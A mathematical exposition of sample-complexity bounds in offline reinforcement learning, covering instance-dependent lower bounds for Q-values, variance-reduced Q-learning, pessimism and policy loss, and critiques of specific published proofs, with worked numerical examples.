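To get a bound for each problem instead of the worst case, Khamaru and colleagues (2021) perturb the transitions of the given instance. Let $V^*(s')$ be the optimal value of state $s'$, and let $\bar V(z)$ and $\varphi^2(z)$ be the mean and variance of the next state's value after pair $z$. With $U$ again the matrix of discounted visits under an optimal policy, define

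$$\rho^2(z)=\sum_{z'}U(z,z')^2\,\varphi^2(z').$$

This has the same form as the reward noise variance, with $\varphi^2(z')$ in place of $\sigma_r^2$. Let $z_0$ now be the pair with the largest $\rho$. The alternative instance keeps the rewards and has the transitions

$$P'(s'\mid z)=P(s'\mid z)\left[1+\frac{U(z_0,z)\,\big(V^*(s')-\bar V(z)\big)}{\rho(z_0)\sqrt{2N}}\right].$$

Transitions to better-than-average states become more likely and transitions to worse ones less likely, especially after pairs that the policy visits often. The new probabilities still add up to 1, because the deviations $V^*(s')-\bar V(z)$ average to zero under $P$. They also have to be non-negative. No entry of $U$ exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no deviation exceeds the span of $Q^*$, which is its largest value minus its smallest. The square bracket is therefore at least 1/2 if

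$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2\,\mathrm{span}(Q^*)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\rho^2(z_0)}.$$

The reward construction needed no such condition because a mean reward can be any number.

The cost in distinguishability is the same as before. Summed over all pairs, the chi-square divergence for one sample is $1/(2N)$, so the squared Hellinger distance is at most $1/(4N)$, the limit in the two-point lemma. The benefit also looks familiar. The mean value of the next state rises by

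$$\sum_{s'}\big(P'(s'\mid z)-P(s'\mid z)\big)V^*(s')=\frac{U(z_0,z)\,\varphi^2(z)}{\rho(z_0)\sqrt{2N}},$$

which is the formula for the perturbed rewards with $\varphi^2(z)$ in place of $\sigma_r^2$. If the numbers of visits stayed the same, $Q^*(z_0)$ would rise by $\gamma\rho(z_0)/\sqrt{2N}$.

But the numbers of visits do change, because they depend on the transitions. A value is therefore linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, and the simple calculation is only approximate. This is the other reason for a minimum sample size. Khamaru and colleagues show that the correction removes at most half of the rise if $N\ge2\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)^2$. As in the reward construction, a change of optimal policy can only make the rise larger.

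In the example with 1,000 records and $\gamma=0.9$, the construction raises the probability of staying from 0.9630 to 0.9672. The expected number of departures falls from 37 to 33, a drop of less than one standard deviation. The value rises by 0.220, from 7.5 to 7.72, while the simple formula gives a rise of 0.214. The minimum sample size here is 162.

### The bound for each problem

The noise in the rewards is independent of the noise in the transitions, so the two variances add up:

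$$\nu^2(z)=\gamma^2\rho^2(z)+\sigma^2(z).$$

This is the total noise variance. The main lower bound of Khamaru and colleagues is that, once $N$ meets both conditions above,

$$\text{local risk at }M\ \ge\ c\,\max_z\,\nu(z)$$

for a universal constant $c$, where $\nu$ belongs to the optimal policy that makes it largest. The local risk is at least as large as the bound from either perturbation. The transition half gives at least $0.044\,\gamma\rho$ and the reward half $0.088\,\sigma$. Whichever source of noise dominates, the larger of these is at least $0.039\,\nu$.

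The reweighting for uneven data carries over too. If pair $z$ makes up a fraction $\mu(z)$ of $n$ independent records, the best perturbation divides each change by $\mu(z)$, and the squared floor scales with

$$\frac1n\sum_z\frac{U(z_0,z)^2\,\big(\sigma_r^2+\gamma^2\varphi^2(z)\big)}{\mu(z)}.$$

The noise term now includes the reward and the next state's value, as in the efficiency bound of Kallus and Uehara. The required sample size also grows, because rare pairs change more and their probabilities must still be valid.

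### Easy and hard problems with the same horizon

A family of two-state problems shows how much $\nu$ can vary. The first state gives a reward of 1, and the process stays there with probability $p=(4\gamma-1)/(3\gamma)$, as before. Otherwise it moves permanently to a second state, which now gives a reward of $\tau=1-(1-\gamma)^\lambda$ instead of 0. Each state also has a second action that gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. The rewards are noiseless, and $\lambda\ge0$ sets the difficulty.

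The first state is worth $(3+\tau)/(4(1-\gamma))$ and the second $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, so leaving costs

$$\frac{3(1-\tau)}{4(1-\gamma)}=\frac34\,(1-\gamma)^{\lambda-1}.$$

Only the first state has random transitions. Multiplying this cost by the standard deviation of a single departure, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, by the $3/(4(1-\gamma))$ discounted visits to the first state and by $\gamma$ gives

$$\max_z\nu(z)=\frac{3\sqrt{4\gamma-1}}{16}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1.5-\lambda}.$$

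Two other passages in the paper print different exponents, but this calculation confirms the $1.5-\lambda$ in its main example.

| $\lambda$ | Reward in the second state, $\gamma=0.99$ | Largest $\nu$, $\gamma=0.9$ | Largest $\nu$, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 323 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

With $\lambda=0$, the problem is as hard as the worst case. As $\lambda$ grows, the second state yields almost as much reward as the first, so an error in the departure rate hardly matters. For $\gamma=0.99$, reaching the same standard error takes about 10,000 times fewer records with $\lambda=1$ than with $\lambda=0$, although the worst-case bound is the same for both.

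### Variance-reduced Q-learning

These differences matter in practice only if an algorithm can exploit them without knowing which problem it faces. Khamaru and colleagues analyse a version of Q-learning, an algorithm that stores only an estimate of $Q^*$ and updates it from one sample at a time. For a sample with reward $R_k(s,a)$ and next state $s'_k$, let

$$\hat T_k(Q)(s,a)=R_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_k,a').$$

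Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards this target:

$$Q\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,Q+\alpha\,\hat T_k(Q).$$

Ordinary Q-learning does not achieve even the worst-case rate. Its target depends on a single random next state, so it stays noisy even when $Q$ is accurate. The 2020 paper by Khamaru and colleagues found a related problem in policy evaluation. Temporal difference learning, the equivalent algorithm for a fixed policy, can achieve the local bound in the limit of infinite data if its successive estimates are averaged. But in simulations, the averaged estimates missed the bound for several popular step sizes, even with large samples.

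Variance reduction removes most of the noise from the updates. The algorithm works in epochs. At the start of each one it fixes its current estimate as a reference point $\bar Q$ and averages the targets $\hat T_i(\bar Q)$ over a large batch of samples, which gives an accurate target $\bar T(\bar Q)$. The updates within the epoch are

$$Q\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,Q+\alpha\,\Big[\hat T_k(Q)-\hat T_k(\bar Q)+\bar T(\bar Q)\Big].$$

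The first two terms in the bracket use the same random sample, so when $Q$ is close to $\bar Q$, their noise mostly cancels and the remaining error comes from the averaged target.

The batch size quadruples with each epoch. Up to smaller terms, the proof shows that each epoch divides the previous error by 16 and adds a new error proportional to one over the square root of the batch size. The added error halves with each epoch, so the last batch largely determines the final accuracy.

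In early epochs, the best available bound on the new error uses the worst-case factor $(1-\gamma)^{-1.5}$. The bound improves once the estimate is accurate enough for its greedy policy to be optimal. If only one policy is optimal, the greedy policy then stays the same, the problem becomes policy evaluation, and $\nu$ replaces the worst-case factor. How soon this happens depends on the optimality gap $\Delta$, which measures how far the best suboptimal policy falls short in the values of the next actions it chooses.

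With $D$ state-action pairs and $m$ epochs, the final guarantee of Khamaru and colleagues is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_{s,a}\lvert\hat Q-Q^*\rvert\ \le\ c_0\sqrt{\frac{\log(8Dm/\delta)}{N}}\ \max_z\nu(z)\ +\ c_1\,\frac{\log(8Dm/\delta)}{N}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{span}(Q^*)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term matches the lower bound except for the constant and the logarithm. The second term shrinks faster as $N$ grows, but it can matter when transitions are nearly deterministic. An outcome with probability $1/(2N)$ will often be absent from $N$ records, and ignoring it can change a value by an amount of order $\mathrm{span}(Q^*)/((1-\gamma)N)$.

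The guarantee requires more than the lower bound does. The starting estimate must already be fairly accurate, which a preliminary run can ensure. One of two further conditions must also hold:

- There is only one optimal policy, and $N$ is at least of order $1/((1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2)$, ignoring logarithms and a slightly higher power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.
- The transitions satisfy a Lipschitz condition. Roughly, if $Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$, then using the greedy policy for $Q$ in place of an optimal one changes the mean next-step error by at most $L\varepsilon^2$, for some constant $L$. The required $N$ is then at most of order $L^2/(1-\gamma)^5$, with the same omissions.

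For $\gamma=0.99$, the lower bound applies from about 20,000 samples per pair in the family's hardest problem. The first condition requires at least on the order of one million, and a gap of 0.1 multiplies that by 100.

### The experiment

Khamaru and colleagues tested the prediction on the two-state family with $\lambda=0.5$. They increased the sample size with the horizon, setting $N\approx57/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 57,000 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 57 million for $\gamma=0.99$. This keeps the worst-case bound constant as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The local bound predicts that the error falls in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, so a plot of the log error against $\log(1/(1-\gamma))$ should have a slope of −0.5.

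Each point on the plot is an average over 1,000 trials, and the fitted slope was −0.45. The agreement is better than it first appears, because the exact formula for $\nu$ also contains the factor $\sqrt{4\gamma-1}$, which rises with $\gamma$. The predicted error falls from 0.0127 at $\gamma=0.9$ to 0.0043 at $\gamma=0.99$, a slope of −0.47.

The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm adapts to an easy problem, but it covers only one small family. It is also less closely tied to the theorem than the paper suggests. The authors chose $N$ on the basis that the optimality gap is at least 3/4, but they define the gap as $\gamma(1-(1-\gamma)^\lambda)$, which is only 0.62 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.15 for $\gamma=0.5$. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so readers can't check whether these sample sizes satisfy it.

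### When actions are tied

Khamaru and colleagues conjecture that even without the extra conditions, their algorithm remains optimal for all problems once $N$ reaches about $\log(D/\delta)/(1-\gamma)^3$. Such conditions are unnecessary for the worst-case rate, since Zurek and Chen's plug-in guarantee does not require a unique optimal policy. Matching the local bound is harder, and exact ties between actions seem to be a real obstacle.

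Consider 1,000 states with two actions each. Every action has the same mean reward, with noise of standard deviation 1, and leads to a uniformly random state. All policies are optimal, and all states have the same value, so only the reward noise contributes to $\nu$. Suppose an algorithm averages $N$ rewards for each action and uses the higher average in every state. The higher of the two averages exceeds the true mean by $0.56/\sqrt N$ on average. This happens in every state, so the errors add up along a path instead of cancelling. With $\gamma=0.99$, the estimated Q-values are too high by about $56/\sqrt N$, but $\nu/\sqrt N$ is only $3.3/\sqrt N$.

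Variance-reduced Q-learning has the same bias, because each epoch approaches the solution of a Bellman equation with noisy average rewards. A logarithmic factor can't account for the difference in general, because if the number of states grows with the square of the effective horizon, $\nu$ stays near 1.4 while the bias grows in proportion to the horizon. The conjecture therefore fails for this algorithm when actions are exactly tied, although a different algorithm might avoid the bias. Nearly tied actions cause the same problem until there are enough records to tell them apart, a number proportional to $1/\Delta^2$.

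## Does an unavoidable error in Q-values mean a worse policy?

An unavoidable error in Q-values does not necessarily mean a worse policy. In the one-state example with 100 records of action 1, every algorithm has an expected Q-error of at least 0.31 on one of the two instances. Action 1 gives a reward of 0.5 in one instance and 0.6 in the other, while action 2 gives 0.2 in both. Always taking action 1 is therefore optimal in both instances, and this policy can be chosen without any data.

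Suppose action 2 gives a reward of 0.55 and everything else stays the same. Taking action 2 forever is then worth 5.5 in both instances, while taking action 1 forever is worth 5 in $M_0$ and 6 in $M_1$, so the wrong choice loses 0.5 in either instance. The rewards recorded for action 1 have the same distributions as before, so the best test still picks the wrong instance 31% of the time. Every algorithm therefore has an expected policy loss of at least $0.5\times0.31\approx0.15$ on one of the instances.

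The lower bound on the Q-error moves in the opposite direction. With action 2 at 0.55, the two Q-functions differ by at most 0.55 instead of 1.0, so the bound falls from 0.31 to 0.17. The policy loss has become unavoidable even though the values are easier to estimate, because the policy loss depends on whether the perturbation changes which action is best.

### How errors turn into losses

Choosing action $a$ in state $s$, and acting optimally afterwards, gives up $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$. This is the action gap, which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. A learned policy $\hat\pi$ may give up something at every step, and its total loss is

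$$V^*(\rho)-V^{\hat\pi}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\,\big(V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\big).$$

For example, if action 1 pays 0.5 and action 2 pays 0.2, a policy that always takes action 2 has a gap of $5-4.7=0.3$ at each step. Multiplying by the effective horizon of 10 gives a loss of 3, which is the difference between the value of always taking action 1, which is 5, and that of always taking action 2, which is 2.

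The formula contains no estimated values, so an error in $\hat Q$ affects the loss only by changing which action is chosen. An error shared by all the actions in a state can't change that choice. In the original example, the value of action 1 differs by 1.0 between the two instances, but its lead over action 2 differs by only 0.1 (0.3 in one and 0.4 in the other). Most of the uncertainty is about how good the future will be, and both actions lead to the same future.

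An accurate estimate guarantees a good policy. Suppose the largest error in $\hat Q$ is $\varepsilon$. The action with the highest estimate then has a true value at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of the best action, so a policy that always picks it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by more than $2\varepsilon$, the loss is zero. But the general guarantee is weak over long horizons. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.1, it allows a loss of 20 when the best possible value is 100.

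### The effect of the action gap

Suppose that the learner in the one-state example knows action 2's mean reward, and that action 1's mean is either $g$ above or $g$ below it. With 100 noisy records of action 1, the best test compares their average with action 2's mean. The table shows the resulting lower bound on the policy loss, still with $\gamma=0.9$.

| Difference in mean reward, $g$ | Cost of the wrong action forever | Chance of choosing it | Expected loss |
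|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 46% | 0.046 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 31% | 0.154 |
| 0.075 | 0.75 | 23% | 0.170 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 16% | 0.159 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 0.046 |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.13% | 0.004 |

The expected loss is largest when the difference is about three quarters of the standard error, which is 0.1 here. As the difference grows, mistakes become less likely, but each one causes a larger loss.

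More data therefore reduces the two kinds of error at very different rates. When $g=0.2$ and action 1 is better, increasing the number of records from 100 to 400 reduces the expected error from averaging the rewards and multiplying by ten from 0.80 to 0.40. The chance of choosing the wrong action falls from 2.3% to about 0.003%, and the expected loss falls by a factor of about 700. For any fixed gap, the loss shrinks exponentially with the number of records. A worst-case bound still shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, because the gap in the worst case can get smaller as the dataset grows.

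Real problems with many states probably have a mixture of large and small gaps. Suppose each state involves a single decision between two actions, and the gaps in mean reward are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the learner estimates every gap with Gaussian standard error $s$, the average loss over the states is about $s^2/4$. With $s=0.1$, the learner's estimate of a gap is off by 0.08 on average, but it loses only 0.0025 per decision. Since $s^2$ is proportional to $1/n$, halving the loss takes twice as much data, while halving the estimation error takes four times as much. If a large share of the states had nearly tied actions, the loss would again shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$ until there was enough data to tell those actions apart.

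### A lower bound that reverses the ranking

Besides their Fano bound for many states, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a bound on policy loss for one state and a single decision, using two instances. Action 1 again pays 1 with probability 1/2. Action 2 pays 1 with probability $1/2-\delta$ in one instance and $1/2+\delta$ in the other, where $\delta$ is at most 1/4. Action 2 appears in a fraction $1/C^*$ of the $N$ records. Action 1 is better in one instance and action 2 in the other, so choosing either action loses $\delta$ in one of them. If the policy randomizes, its expected losses in the two instances add up to $\delta$.

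As in the Fano proof, this sum replaces the triangle inequality. Only the records of action 2 help to tell the instances apart, and the KL divergence between the datasets is at most $8.8\,N\delta^2/C^*$. The proof uses the inequality

$$1-\mathrm{TV}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}},$$

which is weaker than Pinsker's for small divergences but never drops to zero. The expected loss on one of the instances is therefore at least

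$$\frac\delta4\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{8.8\,N\delta^2}{C^*}\right).$$

Choosing $\delta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ keeps the exponent constant, so the bound is of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. The printed proof uses $\delta=\sqrt{C^*/N}$ and a looser bound on the divergence, with 200 in place of 8.8. The resulting constant is $e^{-200}/4$, or about $10^{-88}$, so the theorem is correct but the bound is too small to be useful numerically. Making $\delta$ one quarter as large and using the sharper divergence bound gives $0.036\sqrt{C^*/N}$ once $N$ is at least $C^*$.

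The proof needs $C^*$ to be at least 2. When action 1 is better, its share of the data is $1-1/C^*$, so the ratio of its occupancy to its data frequency is $C^*/(C^*-1)$. This ratio is at most $C^*$ only if $C^*\ge2$. For a smaller $C^*$, one of the two instances would fall outside the class.

### When the log mostly shows the best action

If $C^*$ is below 2 in a problem with one state, the best action makes up more than half of the data on average. A learner who knows this can ignore the rewards and choose the most common action. If the lower-bound proof changed only the rewards to make another action best, that action would make up less than half of the data on average, which $C^* < 2$ rules out. The proof therefore has to swap the data frequencies as well, which makes the two datasets much easier to tell apart.

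Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the most common action is wrong with probability at most

$$\left(\frac{4(C^*-1)}{(C^*)^2}\right)^{N/2}.$$

For $C^*=1.5$, the best action makes up two thirds of the logged records, and the upper bound is 0.3% with 100 records. The lower bound for this range of $C^*$ also shrinks exponentially with the number of records $N$. At $C^*=1.5$, the exponent is $0.69N$ in the lower bound and $0.059N$ in the upper bound, so the exact rate is still unknown.

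This is imitation, and it works only under an assumption about whoever made the recorded decisions. The guarantee disappears if the best action is in the minority. No single penalty makes the penalised-average algorithm optimal for both $C^*=1.5$ and $C^*=6$. A very large penalty makes it choose the most common action, which is right for $C^*=1.5$ but can be badly wrong for $C^*=6$. A moderate penalty works for $C^*=6$ but loses the exponential rate at $C^*=1.5$.

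With several states, imitation is much less reliable. Suppose $C^*=1.1$. The data must contain the best action in each state almost as often as an optimal policy would take it, but about 9% of the records can still be of bad actions. If these all come from states with a total weight just under 10%, the bad action can be the most common one in those states. If a bad action loses 1, choosing the most common action in every state then loses close to $C^*-1=0.1$, and more data doesn't reduce this loss.

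For single decisions in at least two states, Rashidinejad and colleagues found that the best achievable loss is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac SN,$$

apart from logarithms. With expert data, $C^*=1$ and only the second term remains. It comes from states in which the best action never appears. For 100 states and 10,000 records, the two terms are zero and 0.01 at $C^*=1$, and 0.1 and 0.01 at $C^*=2$. The penalised-average algorithm achieves this rate without knowing $C^*$.

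### Why pessimism works

Subtracting a penalty from each estimate before choosing an action is called pessimism. Its advantage is that the learner needs good data only about one good policy. The proof is short. Let $\hat r(a)$ be the average recorded reward of action $a$, and suppose that each penalty $b(a)$ is at least as large as the error in that average. Write $L(a)=\hat r(a)-b(a)$ for the penalised average. The true mean reward of any action then lies between $L(a)$ and $L(a)+2b(a)$. If $a^*$ is the best action and $\hat a$ is the one with the highest penalised average, it follows that

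$$r(\hat a)\ \ge\ L(\hat a)\ \ge\ L(a^*)\ \ge\ r(a^*)-2b(a^*).$$

The loss is at most twice the penalty of the best action, however poorly the data cover the other actions. Without penalties, the same reasoning bounds the loss only by $b(a^*)+b(\hat a)$. This bound can be large, as in the earlier example with only one record of the bad action.

The penalty in Rashidinejad and colleagues is $\sqrt{\log(2A/\eta)/(2N(a))}$ for $A$ actions, where $N(a)$ counts the records of action $a$ and $\eta$ is a small probability. The loss is then at most

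$$2\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(2A/\eta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\eta$, once $N\ge8C^*\log(1/\eta)$. With two actions, 10,000 records and $C^*=10$, this guarantees a loss below 0.15 with 95% probability. The two-instance lower bound above gives an expected loss of only 0.001 for the same numbers. The bounds agree about the effect of $C^*$ and $N$, but the true worst case could be anywhere in a wide range.

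The proof does not require $a^*$ to be the best action. The pessimistic choice does nearly as well as any action that the data cover well, which is useful when we don't know whether the data cover the best one. Yin and Wang extend this to processes with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their bound has an extra term that does not shrink with more data. It equals the expected number of steps left, counting the step at which the optimal policy first takes an action absent from the data. If a treatment has 17 steps and the optimal policy first takes such an action at step 13 in a fifth of patients, the term is $0.2\times5=1$.

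Pessimism is harder to defend when the untried actions might be much better. Suppose, in the earlier example where action 1 pays 0.5 and action 2 never appears in the log, that action 2 pays either 0 or 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a pessimistic learner chooses action 1 and loses 5 if action 2 pays 1. Tossing a coin once and sticking with the result has an expected loss of 2.5 in either case, so its worst-case expected loss is smaller. A hospital would still have good reason to prefer the known treatment, but that reason would be caution about harm or a belief that doctors avoided action 2 because it was bad, neither of which follows from the data.

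### Longer horizons

The bandit construction extends to long horizons with a few more states. The process starts in one of $m$ equally likely decision states. Action 1 leads with probability 1/2 to a state that gives reward 1 at every later step, and otherwise to a state that always gives reward 0. Action 2 leads to the reward-1 state with probability $1/2+\delta$ from some decision states and $1/2-\delta$ from others. The learner has to work out in which decision states action 2 is better.

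A wrong choice costs $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, because its effect lasts forever. But the process spends only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its discounted time in the decision states. Let the data do the same, with a fraction $1/C^*$ of these records showing action 2 and $C^*\ge2$. The learner then has about $N(1-\gamma)/(mC^*)$ relevant records for each decision, so $\delta$ can be of order $\sqrt{mC^*/((1-\gamma)N)}$ without the data revealing the answers. The loss is of order

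$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\ \approx\ \sqrt{\frac{mC^*}{(1-\gamma)^3N}}.$$

To turn this into a probability of failure, one can use the same selection of sign patterns and Fano's inequality as in the proof with many equally common states. Any two of the selected patterns differ in at least a quarter of the decision states, so a policy can lose less than $\varepsilon=\gamma\delta/(8(1-\gamma))$ on at most one of them. There are at least $e^{m/8}$ patterns, and the divergence per record is at most $8.8(1-\gamma)\delta^2/C^*$. For $m\ge16$, $\gamma\ge0.9$ and $\delta\le1/4$, Fano's inequality gives the following result. If

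$$N\ \le\ 0.00007\,\frac{mC^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

then every algorithm has a policy loss of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/4 on some instance. There are only two states besides the $m$ decision states, so $m$ is close to the total number $S$.

The instances here differ in their transitions. Changing the rewards of actions in $S$ equally common states, as in the earlier Fano example, gives a weaker bound over a long horizon, with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in place of $(1-\gamma)^3$. As with errors in $Q^*$, the hardest long-horizon problems involve rare events with lasting consequences.

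Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound of the same order and an algorithm that matches it apart from logarithms. They replace $C^*$ by a clipped version that never exceeds it. The algorithm estimates the rewards and transitions by counting, and then repeats a pessimistic form of the Bellman update:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

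The penalties accumulate along the path of the optimal policy. Apart from a small term for stopping after finitely many updates, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{*}(s,a)\,b(s,a),$$

where $d^*$ is the occupancy of the optimal policy. This is the long-horizon form of the bandit bound, and again the penalties of other policies' actions do not appear.

The amount of data the algorithm needs depends on how large its penalties must be. Rashidinejad and colleagues used a penalty proportional to the largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, regardless of the actual noise. With this penalty, the data requirement would be proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ if each update could use all the data. They also split the data into separate batches for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds of updates, which simplifies the proof but raises the power to 5. Li and colleagues base the penalty on the estimated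 variance of the next state's value and reuse all the data in every round. Each change removes one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Using the variance helps because the total reward limits how much noise can accumulate along a path, as it does when estimating $Q^*$.

The table leaves out logarithms and constants. The last column is for $\gamma=0.99$ and a loss of 1, which is 1% of the highest possible value.

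| Result | Records required | Multiple of $SC^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Pessimistic Q-learning with variance reduction | $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)+SC^*/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon)$ | $10^8$ |
| Li and colleagues | $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^6$ |
| Lower bound | $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^6$ |

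The Q-learning method has the optimal rate only for very small $\varepsilon$, at most about $1-\gamma$, and reaching that accuracy takes an enormous dataset. An earlier method for processes with $H$ steps became optimal only beyond about $H^9SC^*$ samples, and $H^9$ is about 119 billion when $H=17$. The algorithm of Li and colleagues is optimal at every level of accuracy. Chen, Chi and colleagues call it an open question whether any method that doesn't store a model of the transitions can match this while keeping its memory advantage.

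A different gap remains for data from near-experts. For $C^*$ close to 1, the long-horizon lower bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}}+\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N},$$

while their upper bound contains $C^*$ instead of $C^*-1$ unless the data are almost purely expert. They conjectured that pessimistic value iteration achieves the smaller rate. The difficulty in proving it is that an error about later states can make a rarely recorded action look better now. In a small three-step example, they got round this by treating large and small action gaps separately, with a threshold of order $\sqrt{(C^*-1)/N}$. Below the threshold, a wrong choice costs little. Above it, the algorithm almost always chooses correctly.

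### Bounds for a particular problem

All these rates describe the worst problem in a class. Yin and Wang aimed for a bound on policy loss that fits each problem. For $n$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps, their pessimistic algorithm has a loss of at most a constant and a logarithm times

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}d^*_h(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(r_h+V^*_{h+1}\mid s,a\big)}{n\,\mu_h(s,a)}},$$

plus a term of order $H^3/(n\,\mu_{\min})$. Here $d^*_h$ and $\mu_h$ are the frequencies at step $h$ under the optimal policy and in the data, and $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive data frequency. The data must cover an optimal policy, and $n$ must be at least of order $1/\mu_{\min}$, ignoring logarithms.

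The bound depends on how much randomness the problem has. If the rewards and transitions are deterministic, the main term vanishes and the loss shrinks as $1/n$. If only a few of the $H$ steps are random, only those steps contribute to the main term.

This bound uses the same quantities as the variance bound for estimating a policy's value, but it adds up standard errors instead of variances. Suppose there are 100 equally common states, one decision in each, and 10,000 records that match the optimal policy, with noise variance 1. The sum of standard errors is $\sqrt{100/10{,}000}=0.1$. The standard error of the policy's average value is only $\sqrt{1/10{,}000}=0.01$, because overestimates in some states cancel underestimates in others. Policy losses can't cancel across states because they are never negative.

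This upper bound on policy loss does not account for action gaps, the differences in value between the best action and the others in each state. In a problem with one action per state, the policy loss is always zero, but the bound's main term is positive whenever there is noise. The bound also overstates the loss, though by less, when the best actions are clearly better than the alternatives. In many problems, the policy loss is therefore far below the bound.

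Yin and Wang also state a lower bound for each individual problem. It concerns a local risk like the one for $Q^*$, with policy loss in place of the Q-error:

$$\sup_{M'}\ \inf_{\hat\pi}\ \max_{K\in\{M,M'\}}\ \sqrt n\;\mathbb E_K\big[V^*_K(\rho)-V^{\hat\pi}_K(\rho)\big].$$

By the theorem, this is at least a constant times the sum above without the $\sqrt n$, and with an extra factor $\zeta=H/\mu_{\min}$ in each denominator under the square root. If $H=17$ and the smallest frequency $\mu_{\min}$ is 0.001, $\zeta$ is 17,000. Ignoring constants, the upper and lower bounds then differ by a factor of 130 in the loss, or 17,000 in the amount of data.

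A more basic problem is that the proof uses one symbol, $v^{\hat\pi}$, for both the learned policy's value in the original instance, $V^{\hat\pi}_M$, and its value in the alternative instance, $V^{\hat\pi}_{M'}$. The optimal values of the two instances are a distance $D$ apart, so a single number within $D/2$ of one must be at least $D/2$ from the other. This need not hold for the policy, because its value can change between instances. In the one-state example with action 2 paying 0.2, always taking action 1 earns 5 in $M_0$ and 6 in $M_1$, and it is optimal in both even though the optimal values differ by 1.

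The theorem as stated is therefore false. A problem with one action per state contradicts it, because the local risk is zero and the claimed lower bound is positive. The theorem also fails when states have several actions, if the data cover every state-action pair and only one policy is optimal. If that policy is still optimal in the alternative instance, an algorithm that always outputs it loses nothing on either instance. If it is not, the alternative must differ from the original by some fixed amount, and the chance of confusing them shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. The local risk therefore tends to zero even with the factor of $\sqrt n$, but the claimed bound stays the same for all large $n$.

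What the argument does support is a lower bound on estimating the optimal value. If an algorithm outputs a number $\hat v$ as its estimate of $V^*(\rho)$, that number depends only on the data, and the step about $D/2$ is valid. Even for that purpose, the factor $\zeta$ makes the bound weaker than necessary. It enters because the proof treats every record as if it came from the pair whose change is easiest to detect. The reweighted perturbations described earlier count each pair according to its frequency in the data. They give a bound proportional to the square root of

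$$\frac1n\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d^*_h(s,a)^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_h+V^*_{h+1}\mid s,a\big)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

with no $\zeta$. The data can contain at most $1/\mu_{\min}$ different pairs at each step, so there are at most $\zeta$ terms in the sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this bound is at least as large as Yin and Wang's, apart from constants.

An appendix to the same paper proves a worst-case theorem using two instances with different best actions. In each instance, the best action leads from the starting state to a rewarding state with probability $p^*$, and the others do so with a slightly lower probability $p$. A wrong choice reduces the expected return by $(H-1)(p^*-p)$. With $H=17$ steps and 500 records of each of the two candidate actions, the proof uses a difference of about 0.0097 between the probabilities, so the loss from a wrong choice is about 0.155. The total variation distance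 between the datasets is at most 1/2, so the expected loss is at least 0.039 on one of the instances.

On these instances, the unavoidable loss is of the same order as the sum in the upper bound, so no algorithm can improve on that sum by more than a constant factor on every problem in the class. The loss can still be far smaller on an individual problem with a clear best action, and a lower bound for such a problem would have to include its action gaps.

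## What changes when there are too many states to count?

The worst-case bounds on policy loss grow with the number of states $S$, and the reweighted bounds on $Q^*$ divide by the data frequency of every pair that a good policy visits. Neither kind of bound is much use when a state is a list of continuous measurements, such as blood pressure and heart rate, because no state occurs exactly twice and nearly all states are missing from the data. If rewards in different states were unrelated, the permanent error floor for missing pairs would apply almost everywhere.

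Theorists therefore assume some connection between states. They may assume that the values are linear in known features, vary smoothly with the measurements, or belong to a short list of candidate functions. Each assumption also restricts lower-bound proofs, because the alternative instance must satisfy it.

### Perturbing along a feature direction

In a linear MDP, every state-action pair $z$ has a known vector $\phi(z)$ of $k$ features. The mean reward is $r(z)=\phi(z)^\top\theta$ for an unknown vector $\theta$, and the transition probabilities are also linear in $\phi(z)$. Every policy's Q-function is then linear in the features, so the learner has to estimate $k$ numbers to describe it, however many states there are.

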